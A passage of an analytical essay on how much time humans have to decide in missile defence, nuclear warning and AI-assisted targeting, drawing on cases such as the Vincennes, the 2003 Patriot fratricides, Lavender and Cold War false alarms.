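The last two rows show how many more interceptors are needed if people have 30 seconds to decide. An interceptor that starts 30 seconds later cannot travel as far, and the area it can cover is roughly proportional to the square of its flight time. For the Hwasong-15, cutting flight time from 220 seconds to 190 means about a third more interceptors by this rough rule, close to the study's figure. For the Hwasong-18, cutting it from 120 seconds to 90 more than doubles the number, especially as interceptors also need time to get up to speed. At the study's cost per tonne in orbit, the extra 1,500 interceptors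 against ten Hwasong-15s would cost roughly $30 billion to $50 billion, though cheaper commercial launches might reduce that considerably.

Launching interceptors by mistake would also be dangerous. They would have to meet many North Korean missiles over Chinese territory, and interceptors that missed would come down in China or Russia. An operator who fired at a satellite launch by mistake would be sending several interceptors, perhaps dozens, over a nuclear power that had done nothing. The case for automation is usually strongest for interception, but here the country being overflown could well read it as an attack.

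The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency rejected the pessimistic conclusions of the study's first edition, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The American Physical Society acknowledges that better sensors and machine learning might produce a trajectory sooner, though nobody has yet measured how much sooner. If they saved ten seconds, a designer could give a person that extra time to decide, or buy fewer interceptors.

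### Golden Dome and an argument from the 1980s

Golden Dome is the US programme for a national missile shield. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) recount in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that President Trump's order of January 2025 called for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept". They think such interceptors would be a costly, brittle defence that Russia and China could easily get around.

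The plan for the next two years is more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that a first stage, due by 2028, would integrate existing defences against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on the country's leaders (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). The second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technologies. Twelve companies are developing space-based interceptors, with flight tests planned from 2027 and a final test in 2029 (ExecutiveGov, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). But Guetlein told Congress in April that the interceptors might not be part of the final design (Federal News Network, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026).

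In November his deputy said that the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that details of the tests have been hard to get, so outsiders can't judge how much the system did by itself.

Guetlein has said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more and more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and write from the viewpoint of its contractors, but they object that this doesn't specify who decides that the threat has accelerated. They also ask what happens if an adversary learns what triggers a change in the level of automation. They want the rules for such changes written and rehearsed before the first interceptor enters service.

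The slider also has a problem with surprise attacks, which come in peacetime, when the system is at its most manual. A surprise attack on the leadership is one of the two threats that the first stage is meant to meet. If engineers size a constellation of space-based interceptors for zero decision time, a person who takes 30 seconds to approve the first shot may miss the chance to take it. Keeping human control in the boost phase would therefore require more interceptors. TWZ's article *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* gives the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for a constellation able to engage ten targets at once, and a buyer ought to ask how many seconds of decision time that estimate allows for.

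The problem is much smaller in the later part of the flight. A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, and its warhead would coast through space for 20 to 30 of those minutes. The interceptors in Alaska and California that already defend the United States work in this midcourse phase, which can leave officers minutes to decide. The drawback of waiting is that the warhead may by then be travelling among decoys. But the first stage of Golden Dome can work without giving up human approval, since it could be little more than those interceptors with some additions, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*.

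The same dispute arose over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a layered shield meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete. At a Senate hearing in 1984, Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he would be out of the decision. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that he himself had not.

David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in 1985 from a panel that advised the programme on computing for battle management. The software would assign weapons to targets, and Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust it. Its programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could prove wrong by changing them. No test could reproduce a full nuclear attack, so the software's first realistic test would be a real attack. Large programs become reliable as people use them and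 fix the faults they find, but a battle lasting minutes would leave no time for people to fix faults or intervene.

The rest of the panel disagreed, concluding later that year that the software was feasible if the shield was built from loosely connected parts, which engineers could test separately and which would not all fail together. Parnas answered that the parts would still depend on one another's data. The United States never built the shield, so neither view was tested in practice.

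Computers have improved enormously since then, and the objection about programmers' skill has probably weakened. The objection about testing has weakened less. Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's civil-defence warnings as a model of automation that works. Israel decided in advance what should trigger an alert, and has practised with those rules through thousands of real attacks. Golden Dome's engineers can write rules too, but they will probably not have thousands of intercontinental attacks to practise on. A false siren also does much less harm than a false interception over China.

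### The president's minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. A submarine can fire from much closer. For distances up to a couple of thousand kilometres, where the curve of the earth matters little, school physics gives a fair estimate. A missile that uses the least energy to cover a distance R leaves at about 45 degrees and stays up for

flight time ≈ √(2R ÷ g)

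where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. From 2,000 km this gives just under 11 minutes, and the engine's burn adds about one more. A flatter path is quicker still. The physicists Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright studied such "depressed" trajectories in 1992 and proposed that the nuclear powers stop testing them.

The exact timings of US procedure are secret, so the figures here are round numbers consistent with public descriptions. Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines within about a minute. Warning crews take perhaps three minutes to make a first assessment, and officers need four more to reach the president and explain the options. Sending the order and getting the missiles out of their silos takes another five. These steps take 13 of the 30 minutes, leaving 17 for the decision. If the president waits for ground radars to confirm the satellite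 report, as a careful person would, assessment takes perhaps seven minutes longer, leaving ten. Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, the same calculation gives a negative result. On these figures, a president could not receive the warning, consider it and launch before the warheads landed unless officers skipped some of the steps.

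Flight times set a deadline for the president because the United States keeps about 400 missiles in fixed silos and wants the option of launching them before an attack destroys them. Submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later, so a president willing to rely on them would not have to decide before impact. An attack on Washington could still kill the president or destroy communications within those 12 minutes. A government can reduce that danger with successors, airborne command posts and advance authority of the kind Eisenhower gave, though each has its own risks.

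### India and Pakistan

New Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 km apart. The formula gives a ballistic missile between them a flight time of a little over six minutes, or seven including the burn. The American sum of 13 minutes would not fit into that time, and neither country could gain much by copying the American warning system. The physicists Zia Mian, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana studied early warning in South Asia in 2003 and concluded that even good sensors would leave leaders almost no time to deliberate.

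On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile during what India called routine maintenance. The Pakistani military said the missile flew for just under seven minutes, less than four of them over Pakistan. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing no one. Pakistani air-defence officers said they had tracked it from launch, and they did not fire back. India did not publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later. It afterwards dismissed three air force officers.

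On 10 May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said on television that summer that the government had had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. The figure is a politician's claim rather than a measurement, and he made it weeks afterwards while praising President Trump for stopping the war.

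The figure is still plausible. BrahMos flies at roughly 950 metres per second. Pakistan reported that the 2022 missile flew at about 12,000 metres, where a radar can detect it from more than 400 km away. A BrahMos can also approach close to the ground. If it flew at 15 metres, a radar 20 metres above the ground would detect it at about 34 km, or 36 seconds before impact. Nobody has published the path of the missile that hit Nur Khan, but a defender can have seven minutes' warning of a BrahMos or only half a minute, depending on how high it flies and whether the defender has airborne radar.

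Even if Sanaullah's figure is right, Pakistan could have waited until after the impact to choose a nuclear response. One missile could not have destroyed its nuclear force, and its officers would then have known what kind of warhead the missile carried. Those 30 seconds were the time available to shoot the missile down or take shelter. They would have limited a nuclear decision only if Pakistan planned to respond before impact, or feared that many more missiles were following. That fear is hard to dismiss, because a government under attack does not know whether the first missile is the only one.

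### Do hypersonic missiles shorten the warning?

Hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Some are gliders that a rocket releases high in the atmosphere, and others are cruise missiles with air-breathing engines. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) explains that they fly lower than intercontinental ballistic missiles, which also reach hypersonic speeds. Their speed is therefore not new at long range. Cameron Tracy and David Wright modelled the gliders in 2020 and found that drag makes them slower over intercontinental distances than a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory.

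Hypersonic gliders shorten the warning from ground radar. By the horizon formula, a radar can detect a glider at a height of 40 km from about 840 km away, which leaves less than three minutes at 5 km per second. A ballistic warhead 1,000 km up comes into view from over 3,000 km away, around ten minutes before it lands. But a glider is launched by a rocket, and infrared satellites detect that launch like any other. A country that has such satellites therefore loses part of its radar confirmation of an attack, while a country without them loses most of its warning.

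At shorter range, the warning time lost to a hypersonic missile depends on the weapon it replaces. A subsonic cruise missile takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 km and a hypersonic one about ten minutes, so a defender who detects the launch has far less time to respond. But a ballistic missile already covers that distance in eight or nine minutes. At sea, a hypersonic missile may even give more warning than the supersonic sea-skimmer. A missile flying at an altitude of 20 km, to avoid the thick air near the surface, is above a ship's horizon from 600 km away. Few ships' radars could detect a small object at that range, but detecting it at 300 km would still leave 200 seconds at 1.5 km per second, compared with 32 for the sea-skimmer.

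Hypersonic missiles lengthen assessment more than they shorten the flight. A ballistic warhead's path shows fairly early where it will land, but a glider can turn, so officers may not know until late whether it is heading for a radar station, a city or a missile base. Several hypersonic missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Klare reports that analysts fear a conventional strike with them early in a war could look like the start of a nuclear one. Better tracking from space could recover some of the time lost to assessment.

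### What governments can change

Governments can negotiate over where they station missiles and submarines, which trajectories they test, and whether they give notice of launches, but no agreement can move the horizon or speed up an interceptor already in flight. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as BrahMos. Treaties have also eliminated classes of missile with short flight times. A government can make other changes alone, such as putting a radar in the air or dropping a plan to launch its own missiles before incoming ones land.

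In the table, the figures for the ship and the president rest on the illustrative handling times above.

| Attack | Time available | Left for choosing | Fixed by physics | Open to choice or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 92 s from the horizon | 44 to 66 s | The horizon for a given antenna height | Airborne radar; distance from a hostile coast |
| Sea-skimming missile, 850 m/s | 32 s from the horizon | 0 to 6 s | The same | The same |
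| Long-range missile in its boost phase | 165 to 285 s from launch | None, or 30 s with many more interceptors | The reach of an interceptor in the seconds left | Number of interceptors; intercepting later instead |
| Land-based missile, Russia to the United States | About 30 min | About 10 to 17 min | Flight time over that distance | Whether silo missiles must leave before impact |
| Submarine missile from 2,000 km | About 12 min | None, if launch must come before impact | Flight time from a given distance and path | Patrol areas; testing of flat trajectories; the same launch policy |
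| Ballistic missile, New Delhi to Islamabad | About 7 min | None on the US timings | The distance between the cities | Basing; test notices; whether to respond before impact |
| BrahMos into Pakistan | Nearly 7 min (2022); 30 to 45 s claimed (2025) | Less than that, after assessment | Speed; the horizon at a given height | Airborne radar; notice of accidents; whether to wait for the impact |

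## How much time people need

The faster sea-skimming missile leaves officers six seconds even with software. To make the decision themselves, they must notice the object, understand what it is, work out what will happen if they fire or hold fire, and seriously consider refusing. If they skip any step, they are carrying out a decision that the software, or whoever configured it, has already made.

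The first three steps come from a theory of situational awareness developed in the 1990s by the American engineer Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her three levels are perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose an aircraft approaches a warship. At the first level, an officer sees a track at 12,000 feet. At the second, she compares its height with earlier readings, notices that it is climbing along a civilian air route, and concludes that it is probably an airliner. At the third, she expects it to pass overhead in two minutes and fly on. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik stresses that each level depends on the one before, so an officer who has not finished perceiving cannot yet comprehend or project.

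Endsley also devised a way to measure situation awareness. Experimenters freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens, and ask participants what was there, what it meant and what was about to happen. By freezing it after different intervals, they can find how long it takes for the answers to stop improving.

Whether an operator refuses a system's recommendation depends on more than information. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, describe a lopsided incentive in which an operator who wrongly overrides a system takes the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the system. More time to decide does not change this incentive. Experimenters can test whether people are able to refuse by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones, as long as they also count how often people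 reject the right ones.

### Drivers taking back control

Some of the best measurements come from research on automated cars, whose drivers may suddenly have to take over after paying no attention to the road. In 2017 Zhenji Lu and colleagues at Delft University of Technology showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver needs the speeds to predict where the other cars will be, so predicting their positions probably takes longer than perceiving them, even on a simple road.

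In an earlier simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues in Munich gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice to take over before they reached an obstacle. The drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions.

Viteznik interprets this literature as showing that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, gain considerably more between three and seven seconds, and gain little after that. She bases a proposed five-second minimum for lethal decisions partly on these figures.

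The comparison with combat is weak, as Viteznik partly concedes when she says she uses drivers because direct research is scarce. Drivers have spent years looking at roads, and other drivers are not trying to deceive them. They can usually brake while they work out what is happening, whereas an officer facing a possible missile has no equally safe way to gain time. Many takeover studies also measure the time until the driver first touches the wheel or brake, which may happen before the driver understands the situation. A trained crew with a narrow task might be quicker than a driver, but for an ambiguous object, seven seconds is more likely to be too short than too long.

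### Following and rejecting a machine's advice

A person who has understood the situation may still defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

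Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of switching after advice from the algorithm was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. They interpret the higher figure for the middle group as overconfidence caused by a little knowledge. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them both less time and a more obscured picture, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

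Switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), separates switching on wrong advice from switching on correct advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first experiment. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

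| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice from the algorithm | 9.0% of rounds | 3.9% of rounds |
| Rejected right advice from the algorithm | 45.1% of rounds | 44.4% of rounds |
| Estimated chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong | 18% | 8% |

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a tested adviser as for an untested one, while the public hardly distinguished between them. This gives some hope that training can reduce automation bias. But the cadets were volunteers answering a survey, under no threat, three years after the public took it. The experiment also could not detect the other kind of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

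The more common error in both groups was rejecting good advice, which on a warship might mean letting a missile through. Kahn and colleagues caution that some participants may have trusted their first answer rather than distrusted the algorithm. All participants had committed to an answer before seeing any advice. An officer whose screen already shows "hostile missile" has no first answer to defend, so the experiments may understate how readily people defer to military software.

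### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, an arms control researcher, built a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit* that gives people minutes rather than seconds to decide on a launch. They ran it between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

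Salisbury CND's *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* describes a virtual-reality simulation in which the participant plays the president, hears an alarm and goes to a secure room where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. An officer warns that "we will lose our entire ICBM force" unless the president decides before the clock reaches zero. The president then receives three attack options, the mildest of which would cause between 5 and 15 million casualties.

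In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a *Guardian* article reposted by the International Society for Presence Research, Kütt said that most participants chose one of the three options and very few decided not to respond. Weiner added that people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. The exact share who launched is unclear. Riles gives two-thirds in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of an interview with Weiner, while the *Financial Times* reported 90 percent. In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) have deposited transcripts of what participants did and said, which should allow others to check the figure.

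No published results yet compare these participants with others who had an hour, so the experiment cannot show how many launched because of the time limit. The clock runs out when the silo missiles would be lost, but many participants may have thought it marked their last chance to respond at all, even though the submarines would remain.

In a later survey experiment, Weiner asked some people to choose among nuclear strikes, while others also saw an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties, which suggests that they had wanted to refuse but had not thought of it. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente still listed the paper as a manuscript in *Charting a Path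 Beyond Nuclear Weapons* in early 2026, so other researchers have yet to test the result. If it holds, adding a line to a briefing card, which takes no extra decision time, could help a president to refuse when several more minutes might not.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official inquiry used the ship's recordings to reconstruct the seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch.

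1. Iran Air 655 left for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship's Aegis system detected it almost at once. The Vincennes was already exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats.
2. An operator checked the aircraft's transponder, which transmits an identifying code, and reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was transmitting only a civilian code. The operator had left his equipment set to the range of the airport, so he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.
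3. The crew radioed warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies. The airliner could not receive the military ones, and it answered none.
4. Captain Will Rogers told his headquarters that he intended to fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. When it did, he held his fire while the warnings continued.
5. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The recordings show that it was climbing steadily, at an ordinary speed for an airliner. At about ten miles Rogers authorised the launch of two missiles.

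The inquiry calculated that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is far longer than the drivers had, and long enough for somebody to compare two successive altitude readings and notice that the second was higher. But Rogers was also fighting the gunboats, and had little time to check what his crew told him.

With another minute, someone might have corrected the report of a descent, or the airliner might have answered. But time alone probably would not have been enough. Rogers had already given himself about a minute and a half by holding fire from 20 miles to ten, and the false reports became more alarming during that time. The inquiry concluded that stress had probably led some of the crew, once they had heard "F-14", to fit later information to what they expected. Extra time can make people in that state more certain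 of a mistake. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had about the same few minutes and judged the aircraft to be no threat, but it did not seem to be approaching his ship.

The inquiry also faulted the large screens for not showing the aircraft's height. The crew had to read it as a number on a small panel and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A clear "climbing" on the main screen might have helped Rogers more than another minute to decide. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this output. The inquiry makes a narrower claim, that Aegis recorded the correct height and code but people had to interpret them.

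Waiting was also dangerous. The year before, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had failed to defend the ship, and an Iraqi aircraft hit it with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. If the aircraft approaching the Vincennes had been an attacker, Rogers could not have waited until he was certain.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

In the Patriot case, the Patriot crew mistakenly trusted the machine. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The British board of inquiry described what happened on the ground.

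The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply. The board thought the transponder had probably failed without warning the aircraft's crew. The track met all the criteria for an attack, so the battery fired in self-defence.

The board put the time available to decide at about one minute. Viteznik gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact, which is hard to reconcile with the board's account. If her figure is right, the crew could hardly have acted differently. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A short delay would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, even if the crew had not used the time to reconsider.

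Other remedies would have worked earlier. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from around the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to deal with false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. With better links, they might have recognised the Tornado within the same minute.

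Eleven days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. This time the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, apparently meaning only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. Horowitz and Kahn describe the 2003 accidents as failures of people and machines together, made more likely by an established practice of leaving the system in automatic mode.

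A US Defense Science Board study later noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot faced only a handful of missile attacks. If such a system mislabels one flight in 10,000, it will produce about four false alarms over that many sorties, so its operators might see roughly as many false attacks as real ones. Even with 99.99 percent accuracy, the crew therefore still needs time to check whether an attack is real.

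### Time made scarce by demands for output

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time that is inherently scarce from time that is scarce by inducement. Time was inherently scarce for the officers on the Vincennes and at the Patriot battery because something seemed to be coming at them. An analyst who approves bombing targets usually faces no such threat. If that analyst has only seconds for each target, the time is scarce by inducement, because somebody has probably chosen the pace.

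Their example of induced scarcity is Israel's use of AI in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The magazines +972 and Local Call reported that one system, Gospel, raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day, and another, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants. An unnamed source said that analysts "are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another, who used Lavender, described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The reports claimed that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

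The Israeli military denied much of this. It said in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing the *Washington Post*, also think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably incorrect. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. The 20-second figure rests on anonymous sources' accounts of their own work and cannot establish how long a typical review took.

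If the testimony is accurate, no physical limit forced the reviews to be as short as 20 seconds. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, quote an officer who said that another 36,000 targets were always waiting. At 20 seconds each, one person could review that many in 200 hours. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 12,000 hours, or 60 analysts working ten-hour days for 20 days. That is a lot of work, but an army can choose to assign the analysts or to bomb fewer targets. Analysts can check who somebody is days before they know where he is, so a longer review need not give a militant time to leave a building. Only his location and the risk to bystanders would have to be checked in the final minutes.

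Hill and Gerras expect people under such pressure to find their own ways to clear the queue. They may approve recommendations in batches, accept what the AI proposes without scrutiny, or change the settings so that fewer decisions reach them. In all three cases, a human is still nominally in the loop. An inspector could look for signs of these shortcuts by checking how many targets each approval covered, how often reviewers rejected a recommendation, and who changed the thresholds.

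### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

The United States used AI in the war that it and Israel fought against Iran in 2026. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Maven brought information to senior commanders for decision in minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days. When an army corps used Maven earlier, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000.

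Such savings do not by themselves mean that anyone had too little time to decide. An armed force could use the hours that Maven saves to check its targets more carefully, or to strike more of them. But if it keeps only the 20 people, it loses others who might have noticed a mistake.

On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Agahi attributes the strike to reliance on AI assessments without adequate verification of the intelligence behind them. The use of AI in the campaign and the deaths at the school are well documented, but it is not established that an AI system proposed the school as a target or that a reviewer approved it in haste. To settle this, investigators would need to know where the target came from, how old the information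 about the building was, who reviewed the target and how long the review took. If the records were out of date, a reviewer with an hour to read them could still have made the same mistake.

### The case against a late veto

Some writers conclude from such failures that a last-moment human veto is worth little. Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in a piece for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that late human overrides are the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors. He argues that people have more stress and less time when the stakes are higher, so their judgement is worst where the usual rule depends on it most.

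Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They must judge from its movements, timing and surroundings whether it carries explosives or a family. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can put them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is acting on an intuition that fear and tiredness may have distorted. He responds similarly to the objection that every battle is different, arguing that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too difficult for one person under extreme pressure.

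The van example involves a trade-off between missing real threats and killing innocent people. Santoro thinks political and military leaders should decide how to balance these errors beforehand, because operators under fire will not do it consistently. People would still watch the system in use, but they would look for signs of general failure instead of second-guessing each shot.

The Tornado inquiry supports much of this. The crew did not save the aircraft, and narrower criteria, set before the war, might have. But Santoro argues for moving human decisions earlier, and he says explicitly that military AI should not operate without people. His argument does not show that people should decide nothing at the end. His case against the late veto is strongest when the operator has almost no time and no more information than the machine. People with another source, such as a telephone call or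 a view of the object, may have information that the machine lacks.

People also need to see many decisions before they can spot a pattern of failure, but a government that launches nuclear weapons on a false warning will have no later cases to learn from. Hill and Gerras go further than Santoro. They think lethal systems without human intervention are probably inevitable, because people will not be able to slow the flow of decisions. That may be true of missiles already in flight, but a commander can slow a queue of targets by asking for fewer.

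Early and late decisions can also back each other up. Patriot's designers could have narrowed the criteria before the war, and its commanders could have told crews to hold fire on a lone track for as long as was safe. Either measure alone would probably have saved the Tornado.

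## Weighing delay against haste when a warning may be false

How long it is safe to hold fire depends on how the risk of acting on a false alarm compares with the risk of failing to act on a real attack. Waiting gives people time to find a fault in the warning, but a real attack would continue while they checked. A Patriot crew had about a minute to check. A leader warned of a nuclear attack may have longer, but either mistake would be far worse.

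Engineers face the same trade-off when they set a sensor's sensitivity. Signals from other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can resemble those from a rocket engine, but a warning satellite set to filter out every doubtful signal might miss a missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem".

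There were three stages for dealing with a doubtful signal. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If the commander of NORAD saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. The third stage, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in that time, and there had never been a missile attack conference.

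So officers dismissed nearly all the alarms at the lowest level. But operators who get frequent false alarms lose faith in a system and may ignore it or turn it off, as Cazares describes in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*. Making a sensor very sensitive so that it detects every attack may therefore lead people to miss a real one.

### How four alarms ended

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research centre that publishes declassified documents. Somebody had fed simulated attack data into NORAD's computer by mistake. The system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memo to President Jimmy Carter in the Archive's collection. Officers in several places therefore saw the same attack, but all their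 information came from one computer. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, writes that the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. The Archive says NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that the warning was false. By then bomber crews had boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

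On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. A 46-cent chip had been randomly putting 2s in messages where there should have been zeros. Hart and Goldwater reported that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

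Bomber crews had meanwhile started their engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since people had "prevented any irrevocable reaction". In 1985 the Government Accountability Office testified that several false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements may be right, because crews can shut their engines down again, but Soviet officers who noticed the preparations could have read them as the start of an attack.

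On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of five US missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm within minutes, although he could not identify any fault. He later said that five missiles seemed too few for a first strike and that he distrusted the new system. He told the BBC in 2013 that he became sure the alarm was false only about 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened. The William J. Perry Project, which campaigns against nuclear danger, thinks a Soviet launch would have been likely without him. That is hard to establish, because more senior officers and the Soviet leadership would still have had to believe the warning.

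On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that looked like a US missile fired from a submarine. It was a scientific rocket from Norway, which had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase used to order a nuclear launch. Officers followed the rocket's path until they could see that it was not heading for Russia, which took about eight minutes by the usual accounts.

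In 1979 and 1980, people resolved the alarms by checking a source that the fault had not affected. In 1995 they needed to see more of the flight. Petrov had only his own judgement when he made his report, and certainty came much later. Four alarms are too few to give a reliable average time, especially as governments keep most such records secret. But several minutes was enough in most of these cases. A president might have more time than that after a launch from Russia, but would have less after one from a nearby submarine.

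### How much difference a few minutes make

A simple model shows what extra minutes can achieve. Suppose that people take 4 minutes on average to resolve a false alarm, and that in any given minute they are equally likely to succeed however long the alarm has already lasted. Resolution times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution:

chance that the alarm is still open after t minutes = e^(−t ÷ 4), where e is about 2.718

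The chance that the alarm is still open is 61 percent after 2 minutes, 29 percent after 5 and 8 percent after 10. Three extra minutes therefore help a leader who has two minutes much more than one who has ten. They cut the chance of facing an open alarm from 61 percent to 29 in the first case, and from 8 percent to 4 in the second.

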